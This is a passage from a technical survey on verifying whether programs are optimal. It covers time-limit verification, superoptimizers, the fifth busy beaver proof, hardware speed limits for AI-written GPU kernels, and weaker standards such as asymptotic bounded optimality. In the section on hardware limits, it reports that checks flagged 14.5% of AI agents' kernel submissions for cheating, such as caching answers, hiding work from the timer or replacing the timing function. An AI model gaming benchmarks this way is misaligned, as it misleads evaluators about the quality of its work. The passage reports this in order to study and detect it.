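Russell and Subramanian take running times as given. Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, settles the separate question of whether they can be verified, for a wide range of time limits. Verifying a time limit T(n) means deciding whether a given Turing machine takes at most T(n) steps on every input of length n, for every n.

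A correct program can sometimes be proved optimal just by showing that it stays within a time limit. Suppose a Turing machine has to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, and optimal means taking the fewest steps in the worst case. If a machine took at most n steps on all inputs of some length n, it would never read past the n-th symbol of any input, so it would give wrong answers on some longer inputs. A correct machine therefore needs at least n + 1 steps in the worst case, and a correct machine that never takes more than n + 1 is optimal.

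For this task, an optimality checker can correctly decide whether any one-tape machine meets this standard, although there are infinitely many such machines. A one-tape machine that keeps to n + 1 steps has time to move its head left only in its first or last step. It therefore works like a *finite automaton*, a device that reads its input once from left to right and has no memory except its current state. An algorithm can determine whether two finite automata always give the same answers.

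The same question becomes undecidable when the machine has a second tape. Like the agent A_x described earlier, a machine can do its task while it simulates another machine x, here on the second tape, and loop forever if x halts. It is then optimal exactly if x never halts. Gajser uses a similar construction to prove that no algorithm can verify a time limit T(n) for multi-tape machines if T(n) is at least n + 1 for every n. If T(n) is below n + 1 for some n, verification is possible, because any machine that stays within the limit reads only a fixed number of symbols.

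A one-tape machine can't simulate x as quickly, because its only head has to measure the input as well as run the simulation. An algorithm can verify whether a one-tape machine stays within any reasonably well-behaved time limit that grows more slowly than n log n, but not within one that grows at least that fast and is always at least n + 1. Verification is possible below n log n because one-tape machines that fast are so weak that they run in linear time and can recognise only what some finite automaton can.

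The proof uses the list of states in which the head crosses each boundary between neighbouring squares of the tape. If two boundaries have the same list, removing the piece of input between them does not change what the machine does on the rest. A long input must contain many such pieces, so an algorithm only has to examine inputs and pieces up to a certain length.

That length can still be enormous. *Verifying whether One-Tape Non-Deterministic Turing Machines Run in Time Cn + D* (Gajser, 2013) shows that, to check whether a machine with q states takes at most Cn + D steps on every input of length n, it is enough to examine inputs of up to D + 8q^C symbols and pieces of up to D + 12q^C. For a machine with 50 states and a limit of 100n + 1 steps, that means inputs of up to about 6 × 10^170 symbols. For any fixed C of at least 2 and D of at least 1, deciding whether a machine stays within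 the limit is coNP-complete.

The machines in that paper are *nondeterministic*, which means their rules may allow several next steps. The limit applies to every possible choice. *Verifying whether One-Tape Turing Machines Run in Linear Time* (Gajser, 2015) reports the same results for ordinary machines, up to constant factors in the exponents.

Most hardness results in this field rest on conjectures such as P ≠ NP, but Gajser also proves some that don't. For example, no system of certificates lets a multi-tape machine confirm in time proportional to q^24 that a q-state machine keeps to the time limit 100n + 1. His lower bound also implies that when C is 10 or more, no linear-time machine can check the limit Cn + D for all machines. Machines that keep to such a limit run in linear time, so none of them can do this checking, which takes a slower machine.

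Somebody also has to supply C and D, because it is undecidable whether a machine runs in linear time for some constants. *Weight-Reducing Turing Machines* (Guillon, Pighizzini and colleagues, 2021) proves this even for machines that can use only the squares on which the input was written. The paper also shows that the question becomes decidable for *weight-reducing* machines, which can replace a symbol only with one lower in some fixed ordering and so can visit each square only a limited number of times. An algorithm can decide whether such a machine always halts, and every one that does runs in linear time.

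Weight-reducing machines can do any task that a one-tape machine can do in linear time. Given a one-tape machine and the coefficient of its linear time limit, an algorithm can produce an equivalent weight-reducing machine, though it may be larger. A designer who wants a verifiable running time could therefore write only weight-reducing programs. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggested this kind of restriction for robots.

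### Trying every short program

When no theorem covers all the competing programs, a computer can sometimes try them one by one. In 1987 Henry Massalin described a *superoptimizer*, a program that looks for the shortest sequence of machine instructions that computes a given function. It tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on. For example, it found a sequence of four instructions, without any jumps, that returns −1, 0 or 1 depending on whether a number is negative, zero or positive.

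No compiler can always find the shortest equivalent program, but the proof of this relies on programs that may run forever. Superoptimizers avoid this problem by considering only instruction sequences without loops, which always halt. A function of one 32-bit number has only about four billion possible inputs, so in principle a sequence can be checked on all of them. Massalin's program instead ran each candidate on some test inputs, which quickly eliminates wrong candidates but doesn't prove that the remaining ones are correct. Some later superoptimizers use automatic theorem provers to prove this.

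The search soon becomes impractical as the sequences get longer. With 100 instructions to choose from, there are 100 million sequences of four instructions and 10^24 sequences of twelve. A computer that tested a billion sequences per second would need a tenth of a second to test every sequence of four and about 30 million years to test every sequence of twelve.

Newer systems find longer programs by searching selectively. Stoke, which Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken presented in 2013, makes random changes to a program and tends to keep those that improve it. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev used reinforcement learning to find a routine for sorting three numbers that was one instruction shorter than the version in a widely used library. Mirage, a superoptimizer for graphics processors that Mengdi Wu and colleagues presented in 2025, discards large groups of candidates without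 examining each one. A program found by selective search may well be the best, but proving that requires ruling out everything the search skipped.

Researchers have verified that some very small sorting routines are exactly optimal. A *sorting network* is a fixed list of steps that each compare the numbers in two positions and swap them if they are in the wrong order. In 1964, Robert Floyd found a network that sorts nine numbers with 25 comparisons. Fifty years later, Michael Codish, Luís Cruz-Filipe, Michael Frank and Peter Schneider-Kamp proved that no network can do it with 24.

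Nine positions form 36 pairs, so there are 36^24, or about 2 × 10^37, lists of 24 comparisons. Codish and his colleagues eliminated most of them by symmetry, since many networks differ only in the numbering of their positions, and used a satisfiability solver for the remaining cases. Checking that Floyd's network sorts correctly is much easier. A network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s also sorts every other list, so 512 tests are enough.

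These proofs depend on the comparisons being fixed in advance. A program that chose each comparison based on earlier results might need fewer. The number of comparisons is also a different measure from the program's length in machine instructions.

### The longest-running five-state program

Exhaustive search can succeed with a more powerful kind of program, the Turing machine. Suppose a machine has an unlimited tape but can store only programs with n states and two symbols. It starts each program on a blank tape. A program's score is the number of steps it takes before it halts, or 0 if it never halts. Finding the bounded-optimal program is then a version of the *busy beaver* game, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The best possible score is S(n).

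There are only finitely many n-state machines for each n, but no algorithm computes S(n) for every n. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, because any n-state machine still running after S(n) steps would run forever. This doesn't rule out finding S(n) for a particular n.

| States | Possible programs | S(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 107 |
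| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 59,604,644,775,390,625 | unknown |

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the best five-state program in 1989, and anyone could confirm its score by running it. Proving that no other five-state program does better took another 35 years. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, describe how an online collaboration, most of whose contributors had no academic affiliation, finally did it. The group finished in July 2024, according to Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025), in *Turing machines deciders, part I*. The proof has three stages:

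1. Reduce the number of programs. Start with an empty table of rules and fill in a rule only when the machine needs it, because rules that a machine never uses make no difference. Skip programs that differ only in the names of their states. This leaves 181,385,789 of the 16.7 trillion programs.
2. Run *deciders* on each of these. A decider is a program that answers "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". Most of them look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting one, and has no way out. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever.
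3. Write separate proofs for the 13 programs that no decider could settle.

One of those 13 starts to repeat itself only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have discovered the repetition by watching it run. The formal proof about another is almost 7,000 lines long.

Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, has verified the entire argument, including the list of programs. The Coq proof is therefore a certificate of optimality in the full sense, since a fixed procedure can check it. Checking the first version took about 13 hours on a standard laptop, and a faster version takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq has to read only a 121-line file that contains the theorem and its definitions. An attempt from 2003 was claimed to have settled all but 43 five-state programs, but it was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code, and others had difficulty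 judging whether it was right.

The optimal program is not used to prove its own optimality. Its table has room for only ten rules, and all it can do is run for 47,176,870 steps and halt. Proving that it is optimal requires a far more capable computer than the machine it runs on.

With six states, the reduction leaves about 33 billion programs, and Blanchard and colleagues report that about 1,214 of them remained unsettled. The best six-state program known runs for more steps than a tower of powers of 2 whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Nobody could run it to the end, so even confirming its score requires a proof.

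Whether Antihydra, one of the unsettled programs, halts depends on a sequence that starts with 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and an odd number x with (3x − 1)/2. Antihydra runs forever if and only if the sequence never contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance that it halts at about 5 × 10^(−224,394,395). But nobody knows how to prove that it runs forever, and the problem resembles the Collatz problem, which has been unsolved for decades. Blanchard and colleagues predict that S(6) will never be proved, though they admit that Allen Brady made the same prediction about S(5) in 1990.

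The main obstacle with six states is therefore the difficulty of individual programs. A computer can list 33 billion programs, but deciding whether a single one halts may require solving an open mathematical problem. One machine with 25 states halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so determining S(25) is at least as hard as settling the conjecture. Another, with 748 states, halts if and only if the usual axioms of set theory contradict each other. If those axioms are consistent, they can't prove the value of S(748).

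### Lower bounds as certificates

An exhaustive search is unnecessary if there is a proof that every program for a task needs at least a certain amount of time, or of some other resource. This minimum is called a *lower bound*. If a check shows that a program needs exactly that amount, the program is optimal. The earlier proof that counting 1s takes at least n + 1 steps is an example.

Sorting by comparisons provides another. Suppose that a program has to sort n different numbers and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. The numbers may be in any of n! orders, where n! is 1 × 2 × ... × n. If the program makes h comparisons, there are at most 2^h possible series of results. Two different orders must produce different results, because otherwise the program would rearrange them in the same way and get one of them wrong. Therefore

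2^h ≥ n!

Sorting five numbers by comparisons takes at least seven comparisons in the worst case, because the numbers have 120 possible orders and six comparisons can distinguish only 64. A known method never needs more than seven, so it is optimal. An agent could verify this about its own sorting routine by running it on all 120 orders and counting the comparisons, which would take very little time or memory.

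A program can be optimal without matching a known lower bound. The same argument gives a lower bound of 29 comparisons for sorting twelve numbers. The best known method needs 30, and in 1965 Mark Wells used a computer search to prove that 29 are not enough. Before that proof, the lower bound showed only that no program could beat the method by more than one comparison.

The lower bound also applies only to programs that sort by comparing the numbers with each other. It doesn't cover a program that sorts whole numbers digit by digit, because that program never makes such comparisons.

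### Hardware limits and code written by AI

A processor's maximum speed gives a lower bound on a program's running time. Researchers now use such bounds to judge programs that AI systems write for graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation for modern neural networks. A program that runs on a GPU is a *kernel*. The two GPU limits that matter most are how many arithmetic operations it can do per second and how many bytes per second it can move to and from memory.

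The *roofline model* combines them. As *KernelSight-LM* (2026) explains, it uses a kernel's *arithmetic intensity*, which is the number of operations that the kernel does for each byte it moves:

highest possible speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, arithmetic intensity × peak memory speed)

Memory bandwidth limits the kernel's speed at low arithmetic intensity, and arithmetic throughput limits it at high intensity. The crossover point differs between GPUs, so the same operation may be limited by memory on one GPU and by arithmetic on another.

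Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, turn this into a minimum running time, which they call the speed-of-light bound:

T_SOL = max(operations / peak arithmetic speed, bytes / peak memory speed)

One example is a step from the language model Jamba-Reasoning-3B. The step has to move about 126 megabytes, which takes about 0.016 milliseconds at the GPU's full memory speed of 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes longer, and the minimum time for the whole step is 0.06 milliseconds. An agent that knows the byte and operation counts and the hardware's speeds can calculate this limit with two divisions, which would take almost no compute.

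Lin and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, collected 235 such tasks from 124 AI models and had AI agents write kernels for them. A kernel with running time T_k gets the score

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

where T_b is the running time of a fixed baseline program. The score is 0.5 for a kernel that is as fast as the baseline and 1 for a kernel that reaches the limit. The median score was 0.732, which corresponds to a kernel that has closed about 63% of the gap between the baseline and the limit.

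The test also showed that beating an older program is weak evidence of being close to optimal. A kernel's speedup over the standard version had almost no correlation with how close it came to the limit (0.10 on logarithmic scales). A kernel could be ten times as fast as the standard version and still take more than ten times the minimum time.

Other recent benchmarks use similar scores. *CUDABench* (2026) divides a kernel's speed by the highest speed the roofline model allows. One optimised kernel reached 78.6% of the limit on one GPU and 74.8% on another, while the original version reached less than 0.5% on both. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) takes its tasks from systems in commercial use, calculates a separate limit for each, and gives more weight to the kernels that matter most.

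The limit in *CUDABench* depends on the kernel's own arithmetic intensity, so it does not apply to every possible kernel. If it did, a kernel that reached 78.6% of it might already be optimal, and no rival could be more than about 1.27 times as fast. But a rival that moved less data for the same arithmetic might have a higher limit, so it could exceed that ratio. A kernel that scored 100% would be using the hardware fully but might still be doing unnecessary work.

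Lin and colleagues reduce this problem by deriving the number of operations from a reference program for the task, so the same limit applies to every kernel. The limit still doesn't cover every way to do the task. For example, Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 for multiplying large matrices with fewer operations than the usual method needs. The limit also depends on the size of the data but not its values, so a kernel that exploited repeated values could legitimately finish in less than the supposed minimum time.

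In other cases no kernel can reach the limit. A GPU may slow down to avoid overheating, or its fast on-chip memory may be too small to hold data that the kernel needs again later, so the kernel has to fetch the data twice. Lin and colleagues can use a more detailed model to account for the limited on-chip memory. A gap can therefore come from the kernel, the hardware or the calculation of the limit, and an agent can't tell which from the size of the gap alone.

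The relevant limit may also be on something other than arithmetic. *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026) studies database kernels, which seldom do the floating-point arithmetic that the usual roofline model counts, so it uses instructions per second as the limit. A database kernel could be issuing instructions as fast as the GPU allows and still seem extremely inefficient by the usual measure. The point at which the limit changes from memory to instructions is 44.0 instructions per block of memory on an L4 GPU but only 8.3 on a GH200. A kernel with 20 would therefore be limited by memory on the L4 and by instructions on the GH200.

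A measured time below the limit means that the limit or the measurement is wrong. Lin and colleagues treat such results as a reason to check for cheating, and their checks flagged 14.5% of the AI agents' submissions. Some kernels stored the answer during an earlier run and returned it during the timed runs. Others did their work where the timer didn't register it, or replaced the timing function. An agent that times its own code could cheat in the same ways, so its measurements are good evidence only if it can't interfere with the timing.

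An agent can be far from optimal even if it contains a kernel that provably reaches a valid hardware limit. A chess program, for example, might evaluate positions as fast as its hardware allows but evaluate the wrong positions. The limit is on how quickly the machine can do a given computation, while bounded optimality also depends on which computations the program runs.

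## Weaker standards than exact optimality

A program that falls short of the best possible value by one part in a billion is not bounded-optimal, though most people who build agents would accept it. Some weaker standards are easier to verify than exact optimality, others are easier to meet but not to verify, and at least one can be harder to verify.

### Optimal up to a faster machine

Russell and Subramanian proposed *asymptotic bounded optimality* (ABO), which follows the way computer scientists compare algorithms. They care whether the time to sort n items grows like n log n or like n², but not whether one program needs two instructions where another needs one. Let n measure the complexity of an environment, and let V*(l, M, n, E) be the lowest value that program l obtains in any environment of complexity n in E. Let kM be a version of M that is k times as fast, or has k times the memory.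 A program l is worst-case ABO if there are constants k and n_0 such that

V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E) for every program l′ and every n > n_0

Suppose the task is to sort a list, and a correct answer is worth more the sooner it comes. A program that takes three times as long as necessary on long lists is ABO with k = 3, because on a machine three times as fast it finishes as early as any rival does on M. For tasks like this, ABO is the same as the classical definition of an optimal algorithm, whose worst-case running time on large inputs is at most a constant multiple of any rival's. The general definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because many agents decide for themselves how long to think, so they can't simply be left to run k times longer.

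The formula requires the same k and n_0 to work against every rival, which is too strict if programs can be of any length. A rival could store a table of answers for inputs of one particular length and answer almost as soon as it had read the input. For a hard problem, any proposed k and n_0 would fail against some rival of this kind, so no algorithm would qualify. Complexity theorists usually avoid this difficulty by letting the constants depend on the rival. On a machine with finitely many programs, the two versions agree because the largest constants that any rival requires work against all of them.

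The standard is weak for a task of fixed size. If no environment is more complex than n_0, every program meets the worst-case condition. Russell and Subramanian also define an average-case version, which requires only that some k satisfies V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every l′. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long could satisfy this with k = 10^50. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an ABO program unless k were enormous, so a claim that a program is ABO should include the value of k.

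### One program for every deadline

The optimal program for a 6-second deadline may be a poor one for an 8-second deadline. Russell and Subramanian show that a single program can be ABO for a whole family of time pressures. They choose a time unit shorter than any useful program takes, and find a good program for each deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in that unit. The *universal* program runs these one after another and keeps the best recommendation so far.

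With the mail sorter's 2-second, 5-second and 7-second rules, the sequence begins as follows.

| Deadline planned for | Best rule | Finishes on M | Finishes on 4M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | none | – | – |
| 2 seconds | 2-second rule | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 seconds | 2-second rule | 4 | 1 |
| 8 seconds | 7-second rule | 11 | 2.75 |

If the deadline is equally likely to come at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, the best program on M is worth 0.25. The universal program is worth about 0.55 on the machine that is four times as fast. It is worth only 0.16 on M, because the 7-second rule always finishes too late there.

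The factor of 4 comes from the doubling. Suppose the deadline turns out to be t. The first planned deadline that is at least t is less than 2t, and the program for it is at least as good as anything that finishes by t. The planned deadlines up to and including that one add up to less than twice its length, which is less than 4t, so a machine four times as fast finishes all of these programs before t. If the programs for the separate deadlines are only ABO, with constants k_j, the universal program needs a machine that is faster by a factor of 4 times the largest k_j.

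The program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the program acts when the signal arrives. If each second of delay instead reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the right time to stop depends on that amount, which the program cannot discover. Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving the program an *aspiration level*, the quality that the optimal program would have reached when it acted, so someone must already know how well the optimal program performs.

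In a simulation of the mail sorter, the universal program on a machine four times as fast had higher throughput and accuracy than the optimal sequence across the whole range of arrival rates. A designer can prove that such a program is ABO from how it is built, without comparing it with other programs. An agent that inherited the program and the proof could check the proof too, but the proof is about the program running on 4M, a machine four times as fast as the agent's own machine, M.

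### Why an asymptotic claim can be harder to check

No comparable shortcut exists for an arbitrary program. Gajser notes the well-known result that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine's running time has a constant upper bound. If a bound C is given, an algorithm can decide whether the machine always stops within C steps, because a machine that does so reads at most C symbols.

This makes ABO undecidable even for a trivial task. Let the task be to report the first symbol of the input as quickly as possible. For any Turing machine x, let R_x be the following program:

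1. Remember the first symbol.
2. Simulate x on an empty tape, one step for each symbol of the input, until x halts or the input runs out.
3. Report the remembered symbol.

R_x always gives the right answer. If x halts after N steps, R_x simulates at most N steps, so its running time is bounded by a constant and it is ABO. If x never halts, R_x's running time grows without bound as inputs grow. A program that reports the symbol immediately is then faster by more than any constant factor, so R_x is not ABO. A checker for ABO would therefore solve the halting problem.

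Exact optimality is decidable for this same task. The fewest steps a correct program can take is a small fixed number, so a checker can run a program on short inputs to test whether it stays within that number and answers correctly. The weaker standard is undecidable because "for some constant" allows infinitely many constants and sets no bound on which ones to check. The same is true of the linear time limits in the last section. An algorithm can check whether a one-tape machine meets a stated limit, but not whether it meets some linear limit. Like the other undecidability results, the one for the weaker standard requires unlimited memory.

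### Guarantees that come from the construction

Some programs are near-optimal by design for an enormous range of problems. Leonid Levin described the first of them in 1973. His *universal search* applies to problems in which one looks for a y such that g(y) = x, where g is easy to compute. Factoring is an example, since multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right. Universal search runs every possible program at once, giving a program p that is l(p) bits long a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the total time. It checks each output as it appears and stops at the first correct one. If p solves the problem, the search takes at most

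2^(l(p)) × (the time p takes, plus the time to check its answer)

The factor doesn't depend on x, so the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest program for the problem, and nobody has to identify that program. But if the fastest program is 1,000 bits long, which is only 125 bytes, the constant is about 10^301.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces most of this factor with a cost that doesn't grow with the problem. His algorithm starts from any program p* that solves the problem, or from a formal specification of it, and runs three processes side by side:

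1. With 10% of the time, list all proofs in a formal theory. Whenever one proves that some program p computes the same function as p* within a time limit t_p, add p and t_p to a list.
2. With another 10%, calculate t_p(x) for the programs on the list, to find the one with the lowest limit on the current input.
3. With the remaining 80%, run the program with the lowest limit found so far for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching to a better program at the next restart if there is one. Stop when a program finishes.

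For every p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (the time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

The restarts account for a factor of up to 4, as in the universal ABO program, and dividing this by the 80% share gives 5. The constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x.

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes about 2n³ operations, and Strassen's method takes some constant times n^2.81. Suppose an undiscovered method provably takes at most d · n² log n steps. Given only the usual method, Hutter's algorithm would multiply large matrices in about 5d · n² log n steps. This doesn't contradict Blum's speed-up theorem, because the algorithm's speed guarantee is relative only to programs that have proofs of correctness and of their time limits.

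The trouble is the size of the constants. Hutter's estimates are

d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)) and c_p = 40 · 2^(L + 1) · O(L²)

where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which is very short, the estimate for c_p exceeds 10^300 steps. If p itself takes a trillion steps, the factor of 5 is irrelevant, and it becomes a fair description only for inputs on which p would take something like 10^300 steps. An agent that solves many instances of one problem can keep its list of proofs and pay c_p only once, but it would never finish paying. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous", and suggests that better theorem provers might reduce them.

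Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, claims a running-time limit of O(L²) · t_p(x), with no exponential term. This is hard to believe if the hidden constant is the same for every problem, because it would imply that P equals NP. Suppose the problem is to decide whether one particular formula is satisfiable. If it is, the program that prints "yes" is correct, and a satisfying assignment gives a short proof of this. The algorithm would then have to answer within polynomial time, so any formula it hadn't answered by then would be unsatisfiable.

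Hutter also mentions his earlier design for an agent in an unknown environment, which he describes as superior to every other agent limited to time t and space l. The design needs time of order t · 2^l, which is a slowdown by a factor of 2^(2^26) for the chess computer's memory of 2^26 bits. It would outperform the chess computer's programs only on a far larger machine.

None of these programs verifies itself. Instead, a mathematician proves once that the construction works for every problem of the right kind. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the algorithm cannot even prove its own correctness in the theory it uses. Such a proof would also prove that the theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Hutter's algorithm therefore never adds itself to its list, although it computes the function.

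### Estimates from trial runs

Designers can also accept a small loss with high probability. The optimal sequences of rules in the last section depended on knowing each rule's expected reward exactly. In Russell and Subramanian's Theorem 7, a learning algorithm works out the rules and their rewards from examples. It learns one rule for each possible running time. With probability at least 1 − δ, a learned rule earns at most ε less than the best rule with the same running time. With probability at least 1 − δ_q, the estimate of what a rule earns is off by at most ε_q. The designer then builds the sequence l that looks best according to the estimates. Except with a small probability,

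V(l_opt, M, E) − V(l, M, E) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

The three terms come from three comparisons:

1. Take the optimal sequence and replace each ideal rule with the learned rule of the same running time. This loses at most ε, because the value of a sequence is a weighted average of what its rules earn.
2. The estimates may make this sequence look worse than it is, by at most ε_q.
3. The chosen sequence looks at least as good, but it may be worse than it looks, again by at most ε_q.

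Suppose a mail sorter has 40 networks, with ε = 0.02 and ε_q = 0.01. The loss is at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. If δ and δ_q are each 0.0001, the bound fails with probability at most 40 × 0.0002, or 0.8%. Russell and Subramanian multiply only by the number of rules in the optimal sequence, but the chosen sequence may contain others, so it is safer to count all 40. Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 50,000 test letters are enough for estimates this accurate. Halving ε_q would require four times as many.

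This standard is easier to check than exact optimality. Anyone with enough letters and the right answers can check it, including the sorter in its idle time, without examining the rival sequences' behaviour directly. The sorter would learn that it is within 0.04 of the best, but not whether it is the best.

The weakest part of the guarantee is ε, because testing a rule shows how well it does but not how much better another rule could do. The bound on ε comes instead from a theorem about the learning algorithm. Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie had proved such theorems for some classes of rules, with no assumptions about what the correct rule looks like. For richer classes, a reasonable number of examples may contain enough information to identify a nearly optimal rule, but computing that rule may still be infeasible, as in the NP-hard problems about small programs. The guarantee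 also compares the agent's rules only with other sequences of rules, and it holds only if the letters keep coming from the same distribution.

### Tests with a fixed budget

Engineers often ask only whether a new version does better on a set of tests. Moser and colleagues show what this can guarantee. They had proved that no automated search can always find an improvement when one is available and never return anything else, if programs may run for any length of time. Their Theorem 3 restores both guarantees by fixing three budgets: T steps to run a program, B proposals to consider, and T_E steps to generate each proposal. The search then works as follows:

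1. Run the current program for up to T steps and record its score, which is 1 if it outputs 1 in that time and 0 otherwise.
2. Generate a proposal, and skip it if this takes more than T_E steps.
3. Run the proposal for up to T steps. If it scores higher than the current program, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next proposal, and report that there is no improvement after B of them.

The search always finishes within T + B(T_E + T) simulated steps. Any proposal it returns scores higher within T steps than the program under test. If all B proposals arrive in time and at least one of them scores higher within T steps, the search returns a proposal. The budgets T, B and T_E can depend on the program under test, as long as the search can compute them first.

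The same method works for an agent that interacts with an environment, if the task meets conditions like those for a proof by exhaustion and the test limits the agent's computation in each round. One can then calculate the expected reward from a tree of possible histories. The calculation is certain to end but may be impractical, because with 10 possible observations in each of 20 rounds, the tree may have 10^20 branches. If one must approximate the rewards, a cautious test would accept a new version only when it is better by a clear margin.

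A negative result from this search means that the current program is the best of those considered. If the proposals included every program in L_M and the score were the program's real value, this result would establish bounded optimality, and the search would be the proof by exhaustion. A search over a thousand proposals takes much less computation but gives a much weaker guarantee.

A program's score within T steps, its test score, can also differ from its true score. In Proposition 2, Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower the true score. This example of their construction has four tasks, numbered 0 to 3, and a program succeeds at a task by outputting 1. The true score counts all its successes, and the test score counts only those within T steps. "Slow" means the program waits for T + 1 steps and then succeeds.

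| Program | Task 0 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_0 | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 4 |
| p_1 | fast | slow | slow | fails | 1 | 3 |
| p_2 | fast | fast | fails | fails | 2 | 2 |

The test accepts the change from p_0 to p_1 and then the change to p_2. Each update speeds up the program's slow solution to one task but makes it fail another task that it had solved too slowly for the test to detect. With n tasks, where n is even, the test score can rise from 0 to n/2 while the true score falls from n to n/2. None of these programs examines the test or is designed to fool it, so the time limit that blocks the diagonal argument doesn't prevent this loss.

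A program that did all four tasks quickly would also pass the test, so the decline depends on which programs are proposed. It also depends on late answers having value. If the task ends after T steps, p_2 is the best of the three. Testing a chess program at the tournament's own time limit therefore avoids this problem, but a faster test might reward the wrong program. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger budget. In the example, any limit long enough for the slow successes would give scores of 4, 3 and 2. The researchers don't say how quickly the loss could grow if a system adapted to the schedule of these larger tests.

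An agent could instead accept only updates that come with a proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues show that in the unbounded setting such a system must miss infinitely many improvements, because proving an improvement may require proving that the old program runs forever, and a sound theory can't always prove this.

### Bounded inductive rationality

The standards so far compare a program with the best one or with a list of alternatives. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) instead requires an agent to learn from a long series of decisions which advice to trust. In one example, similar to Savage's bet on a remote digit of π, the agent chooses between a guaranteed 0.6 and the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer want a theory that recommends the 0.6 to an agent that can't predict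 the digit better than chance.

In each round, the agent chooses an option, states an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is any rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, for a set of hypotheses if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
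- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. In those tests, the total reward must fall further and further short of the total promised, without limit.

An agent may therefore ignore a hypothesis that promises more than the agent expects to earn, but only after that hypothesis has repeatedly failed to deliver. Suppose each round offers a choice between a remote digit of π and a known amount. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly that. It never fails, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high. Other hypotheses recommend the digit and promise slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits, these also deliver what they promise on average. To avoid overestimating, the agent must earn the larger of the two promised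 amounts on average, so it learns to choose the digit in nearly every round when the known amount is below 1/2, and the known amount when it is above.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, up to that wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, deducts the bid from that hypothesis's wealth and adds the reward received. A hypothesis that starts with a wealth of 2, promises 0.9 and yields 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins. After three wins it has 0.8 left and can no longer bid 0.9. Small allowances let every hypothesis bid again eventually, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent's average overestimation does too.

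This approach also handles decisions that refer to the agent itself. In one such decision, the first option gives a reward of 1/2, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all the consequences of its own program would run into a contradiction like B's, since whichever option it was going to take, the other would seem better. A BRIA only has to learn from the rewards it receives. It receives 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it comes to choose the first in nearly every round.

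The standard guarantees that if some option reliably yields at least a certain reward, and a hypothesis can identify both the option and the amount, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. This minimum may be far below the best the agent could do. When two BRIAs repeatedly play a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, they may learn to cooperate or to defect, and the theory guarantees each of them only the reward it could secure against the worst possible opponent.

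A BRIA also needs more computing time than the hypotheses it judges. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a certain order of time can't itself run within that order, provided that it often has a real choice and expects less than the maximum reward. The argument is diagonal. If the agent did run within that order, one of the hypotheses could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis, and the coverage condition would fail. The auction needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses, which is close to the minimum. But a BRIA's own program is not among the hypotheses it covers, whereas a bounded-optimal program is compared with every program that its machine can run.

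The standard is also hard to check from outside. Both conditions concern the long run, so no finite record shows whether an agent meets them. Suppose an agent facing the decision that refers to its own program runs the auction while simulating a Turing machine x in the background. If x halts, the agent switches to the second option forever and estimates a reward of 1 each time. This agent is a BRIA if and only if x never halts, so no method can decide for every program whether it is a BRIA, although a designer can prove that the plain auction meets the standard.

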